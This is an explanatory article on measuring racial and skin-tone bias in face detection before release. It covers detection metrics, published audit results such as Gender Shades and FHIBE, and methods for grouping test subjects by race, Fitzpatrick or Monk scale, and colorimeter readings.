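# Testing face detection for racial bias before release, and the cost of equal accuracy on darker skin

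## What a face detector does and how its errors are counted

A face detector finds human faces in a photograph or video frame and returns the position of each one, usually as a rectangle, without identifying whose face it is. Cameras use detectors to focus, video-call software uses them to keep the speaker in the frame, and automatic passport gates use them to find a traveller's face before comparing it with the passport photograph.

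Many face detectors miss darker-skinned faces more often than lighter ones. A firm about to release a detector, or an auditor checking it, has to find out whether it has this fault, which part of the system causes it, and how much data, computing and response time a repair would require. Whether a given product needs more training data and more testing for darker skin, as people often say, depends largely on which part of the system misses the faces.

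### From the camera to the box

When a traveller stands at an airport kiosk, the camera sets its exposure and records an image, and the detector searches that image for faces. BlazeFace, a small Google detector for smartphones, illustrates the steps. According to its model card, a short public description of the model (Bazarevsky and Kartynnik, 2021), the software first shrinks the image to 160 by 192 pixels. A neural network then proposes boxes that may contain a face, with a confidence score for each, and a last step removes duplicate boxes. For each face, the detector outputs a rectangle called the bounding box, the positions of six landmarks such as the eyes, and the confidence score. According to the card, faces should span at least 5% of the image in each direction, which is 8 to 10 pixels at that resolution. Even with a good camera, the network may therefore receive only a coarse patch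 of light and dark for a face.

Other software crops the image to the box and analyzes what is inside. A classifier assigns a label, such as an age band. A recognition program turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with a stored template. If the similarity score reaches a preset level, the program reports a match.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) described each stage of this chain because people discussing bias seldom specified which component was at fault. Their example is a camera whose field of view is too narrow to include the top of a tall person's head. The system might reject that person at almost any stage, and its owner would have to trace the rejection back to the lens.

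When a detector misses a face, it produces no box to cut out, so the classifier has nothing to label and the recognition program has nothing to compare. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks for processing travellers. They note that when such a kiosk fails to obtain a face, a member of staff must check the person's identity by hand, which is inconvenient and also open to error. Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fairness in face detection in computer vision systems*, warned that a detector's bias may pass into later software, and were surprised by how little effort had gone into looking for that bias.

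Error rates can also leave out the faces that a detector misses. The international vocabulary of biometrics, ISO/IEC (2022), defines the false non-match rate (how often recognition software fails to match two samples of the same person) as a share of *completed* comparisons. Suppose that 1,000 travellers present their own passports, that the detector finds no face in 50 of the kiosk's photographs, and that the software wrongly refuses 19 of the other 950 people. By the ISO/IEC definition, the rate is 19 / 950, or 2%. Grother and colleagues instead give a similarity score of zero to any comparison involving a photograph that the software could not process, so the 50 missed faces count as errors and the rate is 69 / 1,000, or 6.9%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the 2% would not learn that the detector had found no face for 50 of the 69 people refused.

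### Detection, classification and recognition

Detection finds faces, classification assigns a label to a face already found, and recognition compares faces to establish or confirm identity. The public argument about bias confused these tasks. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of classification by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs for labelling gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023) note that the press generally did not distinguish classification from recognition. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited studies like *Gender Shades* as evidence against recognition algorithms that the studies had not tested.

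Specialists sometimes confuse detection with classification too. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a labelled dataset for face detectors, carefully separates the three tasks but then sums up findings about classification with the words "less often detected".

Confusing face detection with face recognition is harmful because results differ between the two tasks, sometimes in direction. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images. In US mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of false negatives (failures to match two photographs of the same person) but an elevated rate of false positives (matches between different people). In poorer photographs from border crossings, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Someone who applied the mugshot result to detection would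 conclude that detectors favour Black faces.

The evidence that darker skin causes more errors is also stronger for some kinds of error than for others. Pangelinan and colleagues describe two experiments on mugshots of African American men, which compared ordinary pairs with the pairs of different men that the software was most likely to confuse. The confusable pairs were not noticeably darker-skinned, so the experiments gave no clear support to the idea that dark skin causes false matches. But Cook and colleagues found that, at the worse of their two kiosks, measured skin lightness predicted failures to obtain a face better than self-reported race did. A firm can't look up its detector in the best-known public results, because the summary tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cover recognition, not detection.

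### Threshold, overlap and the kinds of error

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and reports only the boxes that meet a threshold. Google's *FaceDetectorOptions interface*, a documentation page for its MediaPipe software, gives a default threshold of 0.5. If an image yields three candidate boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.61 and 0.44, the software reports the first two at that setting. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover a missed face if the third box held a real face in shadow, but would add a false detection if it held a patterned curtain. A miss rate therefore means little unless the threshold is given with it.

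A reported box also has to be in the right place. Testers usually compare it with a box that a person drew around the face, and the usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Let both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels, and let the detector's box sit 20 pixels too far to the right:

- shared area: 80 × 100 = 8,000
- combined area: 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000
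- intersection over union: 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67

At 40 pixels off, the figure falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43. If the tester requires at least 0.5, a box 20 pixels off counts as a found face, while a box 40 pixels off counts against the detector twice, as a miss and as a false detection. Testers choose the requirement. Moussi and colleagues averaged their main results over requirements from 0.5 to 0.65. Cook and colleagues set no overlap requirement and had two reviewers check that the box included both eyes, the nose and the mouth. One detector could get different miss rates from the same photographs under these two rules, which matters when comparing studies.

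Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. If a set of 100 photographs contains 200 faces and the detector finds 188, recall is 94% and the miss rate is 6%. The same calculation with only one group's faces gives that group's recall. Grother and colleagues prefer miss rates because a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks slight, even though it doubles the misses and the delay and inconvenience they cause users.

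False detections are harder to express as a rate because nobody can count all the places in a picture where a face could have been but wasn't. Testers instead report either the number of false detections per image or the share of boxes that are false. If the detector in the example reports 200 boxes, the 188 correct ones plus 12 that contain no face, it makes 0.12 false detections per photograph, and 6% of its boxes are false. The share that are correct, 94%, is its precision. Precision depends on the test photographs. BlazeFace averaged 99.6% on photographs that each showed exactly one face, but 89.3% on a test that combined 60 photographs with faces from each world region with 40 that had none. The lower figure is probably due to the photographs without faces, since any box in them is false.

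Failure to acquire is an error of the whole system, including the camera. ISO/IEC counts a failure whenever the system does not accept the output of the capture process as fit for later comparison, and lists a failed capture, poor image quality and weak algorithms among the possible causes. In the trial by Cook and colleagues, 624 volunteers each used two kiosks. One kiosk failed to acquire 2 of them, or 0.32%, and the other failed to acquire 44, or 7.05%. The failure-to-acquire rate can be higher than the detector's miss rate, because a quality check may reject a face that the detector has found, or lower, because a system that takes several pictures may recover from a miss.

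### What an average hides

Suppose that a face detector has a miss rate of 0.5% for 90% of a product's users and 8% for the other 10%. If 10,000 people each use the product once, the detector misses 45 of the 9,000 in the larger group and 80 of the 1,000 in the smaller one, for an overall miss rate of 1.25%. A firm with a release limit of 2% would approve this detector, even though the smaller group accounts for 64% of the misses and its members are 16 times as likely to be missed as other users.

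The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of people in the test. If the group with the 8% miss rate makes up only 2% of the volunteers, the overall rate is 0.65%. If it makes up half, the overall rate is 4.25% with the same software. Cook and colleagues suspect a similar effect in earlier tests of the kiosk that failed 44 people. If most people in those tests had light skin, the overall result would have looked good. They also offer a second explanation, that the earlier tests used more controlled photography, but their trial could not settle which was correct.

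Published averages across groups also need to be broken down by group. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik report an average recall of 99.2% for BlazeFace across five groups of perceived skin tone, with 100 photographs in each. Recall in the individual groups ranges from 98% to 100%, so the miss rate ranges from 2% to zero, a small difference that the average alone doesn't show.

### Equal accuracy, and between whom

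From here on, equal accuracy between two groups means equal miss rates at the same threshold, with false detections reported alongside. Google's model card *Face Detection*, which covers another of the company's detectors, also treats equal recall across groups as a standard of fairness, which it calls "Equality of Opportunity".

The condition about the threshold matches how these systems are used. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems run at one fixed threshold for everybody, so a comparison that adjusts the threshold for each group describes a system that hardly anyone uses. A separate threshold for darker skin would be especially awkward in a detector, because the software would have to estimate the skin tone inside a box before deciding whether the box held a face.

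The report should include false detections because lowering the detection threshold is an easy way to bring miss rates together. With a low enough threshold, the detector misses almost no one in any group, but it also draws boxes on curtains and lampshades. The report should also give each group's miss rate as well as the difference between them, since a detector that misses 8% of faces in each of two groups is equally accurate for both but still poor. For a classifier that runs on the detected faces, equal accuracy means equal error rates on those faces, and the report should also give the share of each group's faces that never reach the classifier.

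Skin tone is a physical property that an instrument can measure or an observer can rate on a scale, while race and ethnicity are social categories that people report for themselves or that others assign to them. Skin tone corresponds only loosely to these categories, and photographs can distort it. Moussi and colleagues point to two pictures of Barack Obama in which the lighting alone makes his skin tone look different. They labelled perceived ethnicity instead of skin tone, partly for that reason and partly because EU law protects "racial or ethnic origin" and does not name skin tone.

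## How much worse detection and classification are on darker skin

In 2017, three commercial programs that label gender had error rates 12 to 19 percentage points higher on darker-skinned than on lighter-skinned people. In face detection, the gap depends on the detector. On the same photographs, one common detector scores clearly worse on the darkest skin, while another scores about the same on all skin tones.

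### Gender classification

The 2017 figures come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used portraits of 1,270 politicians from the websites of six parliaments (Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The test sets then in use contained few dark faces; in one of them, Adience, 86% of the people had lighter skin. A dermatologist placed each politician on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). *Gender Shades* counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, then ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers mislabeled.

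| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Most of the gap was among women. Error rates were 19 to 29 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. Among men, the difference was 12 points for IBM and 6 for Microsoft, while Face++ was very slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men. Skin tone alone can't easily explain that pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

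Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates make sense only as the share of each group that the software mislabelled, which is also how they discuss them. Their paper defines the error rate differently, as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But on the South African portraits, they report a 23.8% error rate for Microsoft on darker-skinned women and no errors on men. If 23.8% of the "female" labels had been wrong, the people who received them would have been men, and those would have counted as errors on men.

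A more serious concern is that skin type and country were closely linked in this test. About 97% of the European politicians had lighter skin and 86% of the African politicians had darker skin. The European portraits also tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose, so the gap could have come from the photography. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the 437 South African portraits separately, because they had consistent lighting and a mix of skin types. The error rate on darker-skinned women was still 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, while none of the three made an error on lighter-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as roughly 10%, which would still leave a large gap.

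Official portraits are also easy photographs, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary ones.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after the first results had become public. Overall error on the same portraits had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points at the three companies. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points after updates that the companies released within seven months. The largest fall exceeds Microsoft's original error of 20.8%, so it must belong to IBM or Face++, and it would have left that company with an error of about 4%. None of the three started above 34.7%, so each removed at least half of its error on darker-skinned women, and a gap as large as the original was evidently avoidable.

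Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, about as bad as the named companies' classifiers had been in 2017. This suggests that the named companies improved because of the publicity rather than general progress in the industry. But *Gender Shades* had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, and their classifiers may have improved from a worse start. Both audits also used the same portraits, which Buolamwini and Gebru had made available for download. The companies could have tuned their software to these portraits, so the fall in error rates may overstate the improvement on photographs of other people.

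In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two older general-purpose models that handle both images and text. CLIP often got gender wrong when a person's hairstyle was unusual for their gender, such as long hair on someone who uses he/him. BLIP-2 chose the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use she/her. The paper reports these errors by pronoun and hairstyle rather than skin tone, so they do not update the 2017 gap. They do fit the earlier suggestion that classifiers respond to presentation as well as to skin. In another test, when asked what crime the person in a photograph had been convicted of, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin.

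### Detection on clean and damaged photographs

Two studies from 2021 found that detectors failed more often on darker faces. *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection*, by Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues, tested five detectors and found that four were most likely to miss faces in groups with dark skin. The exception was an early sign that the problem varies from one detector to another. *Ethics of AI*, by Ferreira, Almeida and colleagues, tested detectors built on several neural-network designs and found higher error rates in photographs of both Black men and Black women.

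Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, measured how much a detector's output changes when a photograph is damaged. They took 66,662 photographs from four public datasets and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They then ran all the images, more than five million, through commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

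Because the datasets had no usable boxes around the faces to compare against, Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the undamaged photograph as the correct answer. A high score means that the detector drew the same boxes on the damaged photograph, whether or not those boxes were right. If a detector finds 98 of 100 lighter-skinned faces and 80 of 100 darker-skinned faces in undamaged photographs, and blur makes it lose half of each, it still finds 49 and 40. By this method the detector is equally robust for both groups, although it missed 2% of the lighter-skinned faces and 20% of the darker-skinned faces before the blur. A firm therefore can't use the study to learn how many faces its detector misses in undamaged photographs.

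Only one of the four datasets, Facebook's Casual Conversations, has labels for skin type. On its photographs, which are single frames from videos of actors, all six detectors were significantly less robust on darker skin. The gap was widest among the youngest people and, surprisingly, shrank to zero in dim light. The method may be partly responsible, because a face that the detector had already missed in the dim original could not be counted as lost. The commercial detectors were no less biased than the academic ones, and one of them had the largest gaps by skin type.

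"Significantly" here means that the gap is unlikely to arise by chance alone, and with this much data even a small gap can meet that standard. Dooley and colleagues used 21,444 frames from Casual Conversations to make 1.6 million damaged images. The dataset has only 3,011 actors, so each appears about seven times or more on average, and repeated pictures of the same person make a small difference look more certain than it is. The damage was also simulated, and software that adds snow or blur to a finished picture does not reproduce what happens when a camera underexposes a dark face.

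### Detection scores by skin tone

The most detailed recent figures come from FHIBE, a benchmark that Xiang and colleagues built at Sony AI. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people in 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the photographs come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in COCO, a widely used general image collection. Participants described their skin by choosing from six colours matched to the Fitzpatrick types. Xiang and colleagues tested two detectors with publicly available code, MTCNN and RetinaFace, without training either on FHIBE.

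The measure is average recall, which differs from one minus the miss rate. It is the share of faces detected, averaged over ten requirements for how much the detector's box must overlap the human-drawn box, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A face whose boxes overlap by 0.82 passes the seven requirements from 0.5 to 0.8 and fails the other three, so it contributes 0.7. A missed face contributes zero. A detector that found every face with that much overlap would therefore score only 0.7. Even people would struggle to score 1, because when two teams of annotators drew boxes around the same FHIBE faces, the boxes overlapped by 0.93 on average, which is below the strictest requirement.

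Xiang and colleagues list the detectors' scores by skin type in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, along with the same detectors' scores on WIDER FACE, an older set of photographs.

| Detector and photographs | VI (darkest) | V | IV | III | II | I (lightest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN on FHIBE | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RetinaFace on FHIBE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
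| MTCNN on WIDER FACE | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| RetinaFace on WIDER FACE | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On FHIBE, MTCNN scored nine points lower on the darkest skin than on type II, and five points lower than on the lightest. RetinaFace's scores stayed within one point. Both detectors received the same photographs, so the images of dark faces must have contained enough information for a detector to find them about as well as light ones. MTCNN's shortfall must therefore come from its design or training. The results on WIDER FACE look similar, with MTCNN six points worse on type VI than on type I and RetinaFace showing no steady trend. On COCO, both detectors did a point or two better on darker skin, but that comparison has only 149 darker-skinned faces.

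A nine-point gap in average recall could correspond to quite different gaps in the miss rate. The score is roughly the share of faces found multiplied by the average score of a found face. If found faces average 0.8 in both groups, then:

- type VI: 0.63 / 0.8 = 79% found, a miss rate of 21%
- type II: 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% found, a miss rate of 10%

The gap in the miss rate is then 11 points, close to the smallest difference between darker and lighter skin in the 2017 gender tests (11.8 points, for Face++). But MTCNN might have found every face in both groups and drawn looser boxes around the darker ones, in which case the gap is zero. Loose boxes might do harm at a passport gate that crops the image to the box, but may do none in a camera that only has to focus.

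Xiang and colleagues also compare the groups' median scores, which are an even weaker measure of missed faces. Because a missed face scores zero, a group's median stays above zero as long as the detector finds more than half of its faces. The medians also change in coarse steps. For MTCNN, the reported disparity by skin type is 12%, which is what medians of 0.7 and 0.8, one step apart, would produce (1 − 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.125). The worst group by median is type I, the lightest, whereas the worst by average is type VI. Several groups probably share the same median, which would make the choice of a "worst" one close to arbitrary.

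The two kiosks that Cook and colleagues tested gave very different results on the same people, as did MTCNN and RetinaFace. An auditor who hears that "face detection" is some number of points worse on darker skin should ask which detector was tested.

### Sex, age and the framing of the photograph

In the 2017 gender tests, error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 points higher for women than for men, but face detectors generally do worse on men. Dooley and colleagues compared six detectors on four datasets. Damage to the photograph affected masculine-looking people more in 19 of the 24 combinations and feminine-looking people more in four, with no difference in one. On FHIBE, MTCNN scored three points lower for people who use he/him than for people who use she/her, and RetinaFace scored two points lower. On WIDER FACE, the gap between men and women was eight points for MTCNN and five for RetinaFace.

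Hair may explain part of this. Xiang and colleagues traced some of RetinaFace's gap to photographs in which no hair was visible. The men in those photographs were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while the women were more likely to be wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Dooley and colleagues had guessed that the size of the head in the picture, including hair, might matter, but they had no data to test the idea. Whatever the cause, a firm can't assume that its detector will do worst on darker-skinned women just because the gender classifiers did.

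For some detectors, age deserves as much attention as skin tone. RetinaFace scored 0.80 on people aged 18 to 29 and 0.77 on people over 60. That gap was larger than any it showed between skin types on FHIBE. In Dooley and colleagues' tests, the oldest group always did worse than the middle-aged one. Age and skin tone can also combine. Among combined groups, MTCNN's medians differed most between men over 60 with type V skin and men under 30 with type I skin.

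But these combinations differ from one detector to the next. When Xiang and colleagues grouped people by pronoun, skin type and ancestry, RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin and best on women of Asian ancestry with type I skin. MTCNN did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin and best on women of African ancestry with type II skin. The researchers compared only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons, but ten people is very few. Some people may also be in the wrong group. When experts at Sony checked samples of the labels for apparent skin tone, they agreed with only 53% of one supplier's labels and 48% of another's. Such errors usually make a gap between skin types look smaller than it is, so MTCNN's true gap could be wider than nine points.

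Differences in how people took the photographs can also be mistaken for differences between the people in them. MTCNN's median score was lowest on photographs from Kenya and highest on those from Italy, which seems to fit an effect of skin tone. RetinaFace's was lowest on photographs from India and highest on those from Angola, which does not fit that pattern. Xiang and colleagues found that the Angolan photographs tended to show people closer to the camera and nearer the middle of the frame, which they think probably made the faces easier to detect. Posture affected both detectors more than skin type did, and both did worst on people lying down.

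Score differences between skin tones can mislead in person detection, the related task of finding whole bodies in an image. On FHIBE, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 0.92 on the darkest skin and 0.88 on the lightest. On FACET, another fairness benchmark, it scored 0.79 on the darkest and 0.81 on the lightest. A firm could have reported a bias in either direction by choosing its test set. When Xiang and colleagues restricted the FHIBE comparison to photographs in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones.

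They did not report the same restricted comparison by skin tone for MTCNN's face detection scores, so some of its nine-point gap may also come from the framing of the photographs. RetinaFace's even scores across skin tones come from fairly easy pictures. FHIBE accepted only clear photographs from cameras of at least eight megapixels, and both detectors scored higher on it than on WIDER FACE or COCO. Both detectors predate the benchmark by several years, so a firm with a newer one would have to run it on FHIBE, and on photographs from the firm's own cameras, to measure its gap.

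## Choosing the test groups and measuring skin tone

To measure a gap on its own cameras, a firm has to sort its test subjects into groups. It can ask people their race, have someone judge their ethnicity from a photograph, rate their skin against a chart, or measure it with an instrument. Mistakes in sorting can hide a large part of a gap. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of darker-skinned faces and 2% of lighter-skinned ones, and that the tester has two groups of equal size but puts 20% of each in the wrong one:

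- "darker" group: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%
- "lighter" group: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The real gap is 8 points, but the tester reports 4.8.

### Race, Fitzpatrick type and Monk tone

Self-reported race is easy to collect, and a firm needs it to find out whether a product works worse for a socially defined group. It is a rough guide to skin tone, and its categories differ between countries and change over time. It still predicts skin lightness better than the Fitzpatrick scale, the most widely used skin scale. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) took instrument readings of skin lightness from 181 Black and 164 White volunteers. Race accounted for 72% of the variation in lightness, and self-reported Fitzpatrick type for 48%.

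The Fitzpatrick scale is a poor measure of skin tone because it classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin, and added types V and VI in 1988 to cover darker skin. People get their type by answering questions about how they burn and tan, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Howard and colleagues found that measured lightness changed little from one type to the next among volunteers of the same race. They also object to assigning Fitzpatrick types from photographs, as the dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*, because a photograph does not show how skin reacts to the sun. By that argument, the *Gender Shades* labels are ratings of how dark a face looks. Such ratings may be good enough for separating Finnish from Rwandan politicians, but less so for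 people near the middle of the scale.

The Monk scale is a palette of ten skin tones by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which Google released in 2022. Monk wanted to represent more people than the Fitzpatrick scale does, with few enough shades that raters could tell them apart. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, had about 1,750 volunteers rate their own skin and compared the answers with instrument readings, which ranged in lightness from about 30 to 70. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units of lightness and one Monk step to 7.4, so the Monk scale picks up smaller differences. But its five lightest swatches were a poor match for the skin of the people who chose them, and how Monk selected the colours is not public. The team's own ten-colour scale, based on 2,517 instrument readings, did better, at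 4.9 units per step.

### Instrument readings and the typology angle

A colorimeter is a hand-held device that touches the skin, lights a small patch with its own lamps and records the reflected colour. Room lighting and camera settings therefore don't affect the reading. Each reading gives L* for lightness, a* for the green-red balance and b* for the blue-yellow balance. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.98 between repeated colorimeter readings, where 1 is perfect. Two raters using the Monk scale in person reached 0.75 on a similar measure.

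Many studies combine two of the three numbers into the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

- L* 65 and b* 15: (65 − 50) / 15 = 1, which gives 45°
- L* 35 and b* 15: (35 − 50) / 15 = −1, which gives −45°

In the usual bands, 45° is "light" (41° to 55°) and −45° is "dark" (below −30°). "Intermediate", "tan" and "brown" lie between them.

The angle depends on how yellow the skin is as well as how light. If two people both have an L* of 60, one with a b* of 10 has an angle of 45°, or "light", while one with a b* of 20 has an angle of 27°, or "tan", which is two bands darker. Below an L* of 50, yellower skin counts as lighter instead. The formula also leaves out a*, and its inventors worked only with people of European ancestry. A tester who wants to measure lightness can use L* alone.

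Instruments can also give different readings for the same person. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, one costing about $8,500 and the other about $1,500. Each gave consistent readings, but the cheaper one gave ITA values 36° lower on average, and it placed one person with self-described very light skin in the "dark" band. Under a draft US guideline for pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, at least 12.5% of test subjects should have an ITA below −50°. Two of the 52 people (4%) qualified when measured with the more expensive device, and nine (17%) did with the cheaper one. A firm could meet a quota like this through its choice of device, so it should name the device in its report and check some readings against another make.

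### Skin tone in a photograph

The brightness of a face in a photograph depends on how much light falls on the skin, how much the skin reflects and how the camera sets its exposure. Skin that reflects 20% of the light under a bright lamp sends the camera as much light as skin that reflects 40% under a lamp half as bright. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of skin colour in digital human characters, found that this ambiguity still affected even a careful method of averaging skin pixels when the lighting was unknown.

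Howard and colleagues estimated skin lightness (L*) from photographs of volunteers, taken at one test facility under standard office lighting but with many cameras and over several years. The estimates from a single person's darkest and lightest pictures differed by 38 or 39 units on average, while the average difference between Black and White volunteers was only 13 units. The estimates had a correlation of 0.45 with colorimeter readings. This rose to 0.92 when the researchers used one camera and corrected for the brightness of a plain grey background. That method is a workable substitute for a firm without a colorimeter.

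Poor measurements can also make race look like the cause of a problem that comes from skin lightness. Howard and colleagues simulated recognition scores that depended on lightness, age and gender but not on race, then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to see which factors it selected. With colorimeter readings, it selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. When lightness was measured from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected race in almost every run and lightness in only 29%. The kiosk trial, which found that lightness predicted failures better than race did, used instrument readings.

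Human raters partly correct for lighting. Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people taken with three cameras. One camera made faces about 22 units darker than another, but the ratings moved by the equivalent of only 2 to 4 units. The subject's race affected ratings much more. Raters of all races judged Black subjects to be darker than White subjects with the same measured lightness, by the equivalent of 13 units on the team's own scale and 18 on the Monk scale. Eight subjects are too few to estimate this bias precisely. But if it is anywhere near that large, a Monk rating from a photograph partly reflects the subject's race, and a gap in detection accuracy between Monk tones can't be attributed to skin tone alone.

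Raters also disagree. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, found that photographers in India tended to rate one subject as Monk 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States chose 5 to 7. They recommend at least ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total. When they combined ratings from five countries, the result came within one step of Monk's own judgement for 18 of 19 subjects. This is good evidence that people can learn to use the scale as Monk does, but weaker evidence about the skin itself, because Monk was also judging by eye and averaging more raters does not remove a bias they all share.

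Published datasets often give too little detail to check for such problems. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers with skin tone labels. Only nine fully described the labelling, the uncertainty and the spread of tones, and four used racial terms such as "Asian-skin" as labels. In their experiment, raters agreed more when they saw a face than when they saw only a patch of skin, possibly because the face gave them clues about race.

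Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, defend measuring the skin colour in the photograph, since that is all the software receives. This is reasonable when testing a detector on its own, but it can hide a fault in a whole product, because a camera that overexposes some dark faces would move those people into the lighter group. A firm is better off grouping people by measured skin tone and separately recording how light each face appears in the image, which may help explain why the detector missed a face.

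### Automatic estimators

The simplest software finds the skin in a photograph, averages its colour and converts the result to an ITA band. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that an automated method matched the raters' consensus about as well as two raters matched each other, but only on mugshot-style pictures. Results are poor when the lighting is uncontrolled. In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) computed ITA for 920 patches of healthy skin and matched the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick type for 23% of them. Guessing type II every time would have matched 51%. Some of the mismatch arises because Fitzpatrick labels do not describe colour.

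*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) used six visual categories instead, and ITA was still right only 25% of the time. Five older open models that handle images and text scored 40% to 49%, and a model trained on the dataset scored 74%. But about three-quarters of its pictures are computer-generated, so most of the labels can't be checked against real skin.

SkinToneNet, a neural network from March 2026, estimates a person's Monk skin tone from the whole picture, including the surroundings, which give clues about the lighting. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained it on photographs of people whose skin tone one annotator had labelled, then tested it on other people and other datasets.

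| Test photographs | Exact tone | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Its own dataset | 43% | 87% |
| Monk's example photographs | 40% | 86% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 28% |

On its own dataset, SkinToneNet did about as well as people. The human annotators chose exactly the same tone 39% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. A firm's photographs will come from other sources, so a better guide is how SkinToneNet did on Casual Conversations and FACET, where its estimates were off by two steps or more for about 30% of faces. SkinToneNet also fails in extreme lighting, where a face detector most needs testing. It is useful for a rough check on whether a large dataset contains enough dark skin, but too inaccurate for assigning individual test subjects to groups.

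High scores for such software are suspect. When Matias and colleagues used photographs of the same people for both training and testing, balanced accuracy reached 90%, but it fell to 36% when they tested the network on people who weren't in the training photographs.

Automatic labelling can also hide missed faces in tests of face detection. Most skin-tone estimators need another program to find the face first, and Schumann and colleagues warn that this can leave under-represented groups with missing labels. If a firm used its own detector for this step, any face it missed would get no skin tone and would drop out of its group. A detector that missed 20 of 100 dark-skinned faces would then score 80 out of 80 instead of 80 out of 100.

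### Whether hue matters

Two people with equally light skin can look different because one has redder skin and the other yellower. Thong and colleagues measure this with the hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), where a higher angle means yellower skin. They split faces at a lightness (L*) of 60 and a hue angle of 55° to make four groups. Faces with dark, yellowish skin made up only 6% of one common face dataset and 5% of another. When the researchers changed the hue of faces in photographs, classifiers tended to label the redder versions as smiling more often.

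These results don't show that a face *detector* misses yellower skin more often, because their tests covered cropping, recognition and classification. Hue is also harder to measure than lightness. In the comparison by Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, the two devices' readings correlated at 0.98 for L* but only 0.36 for a*. A colorimeter records a* and b* along with L*, so a firm that uses one should keep all three values, but it makes sense to group by lightness first.

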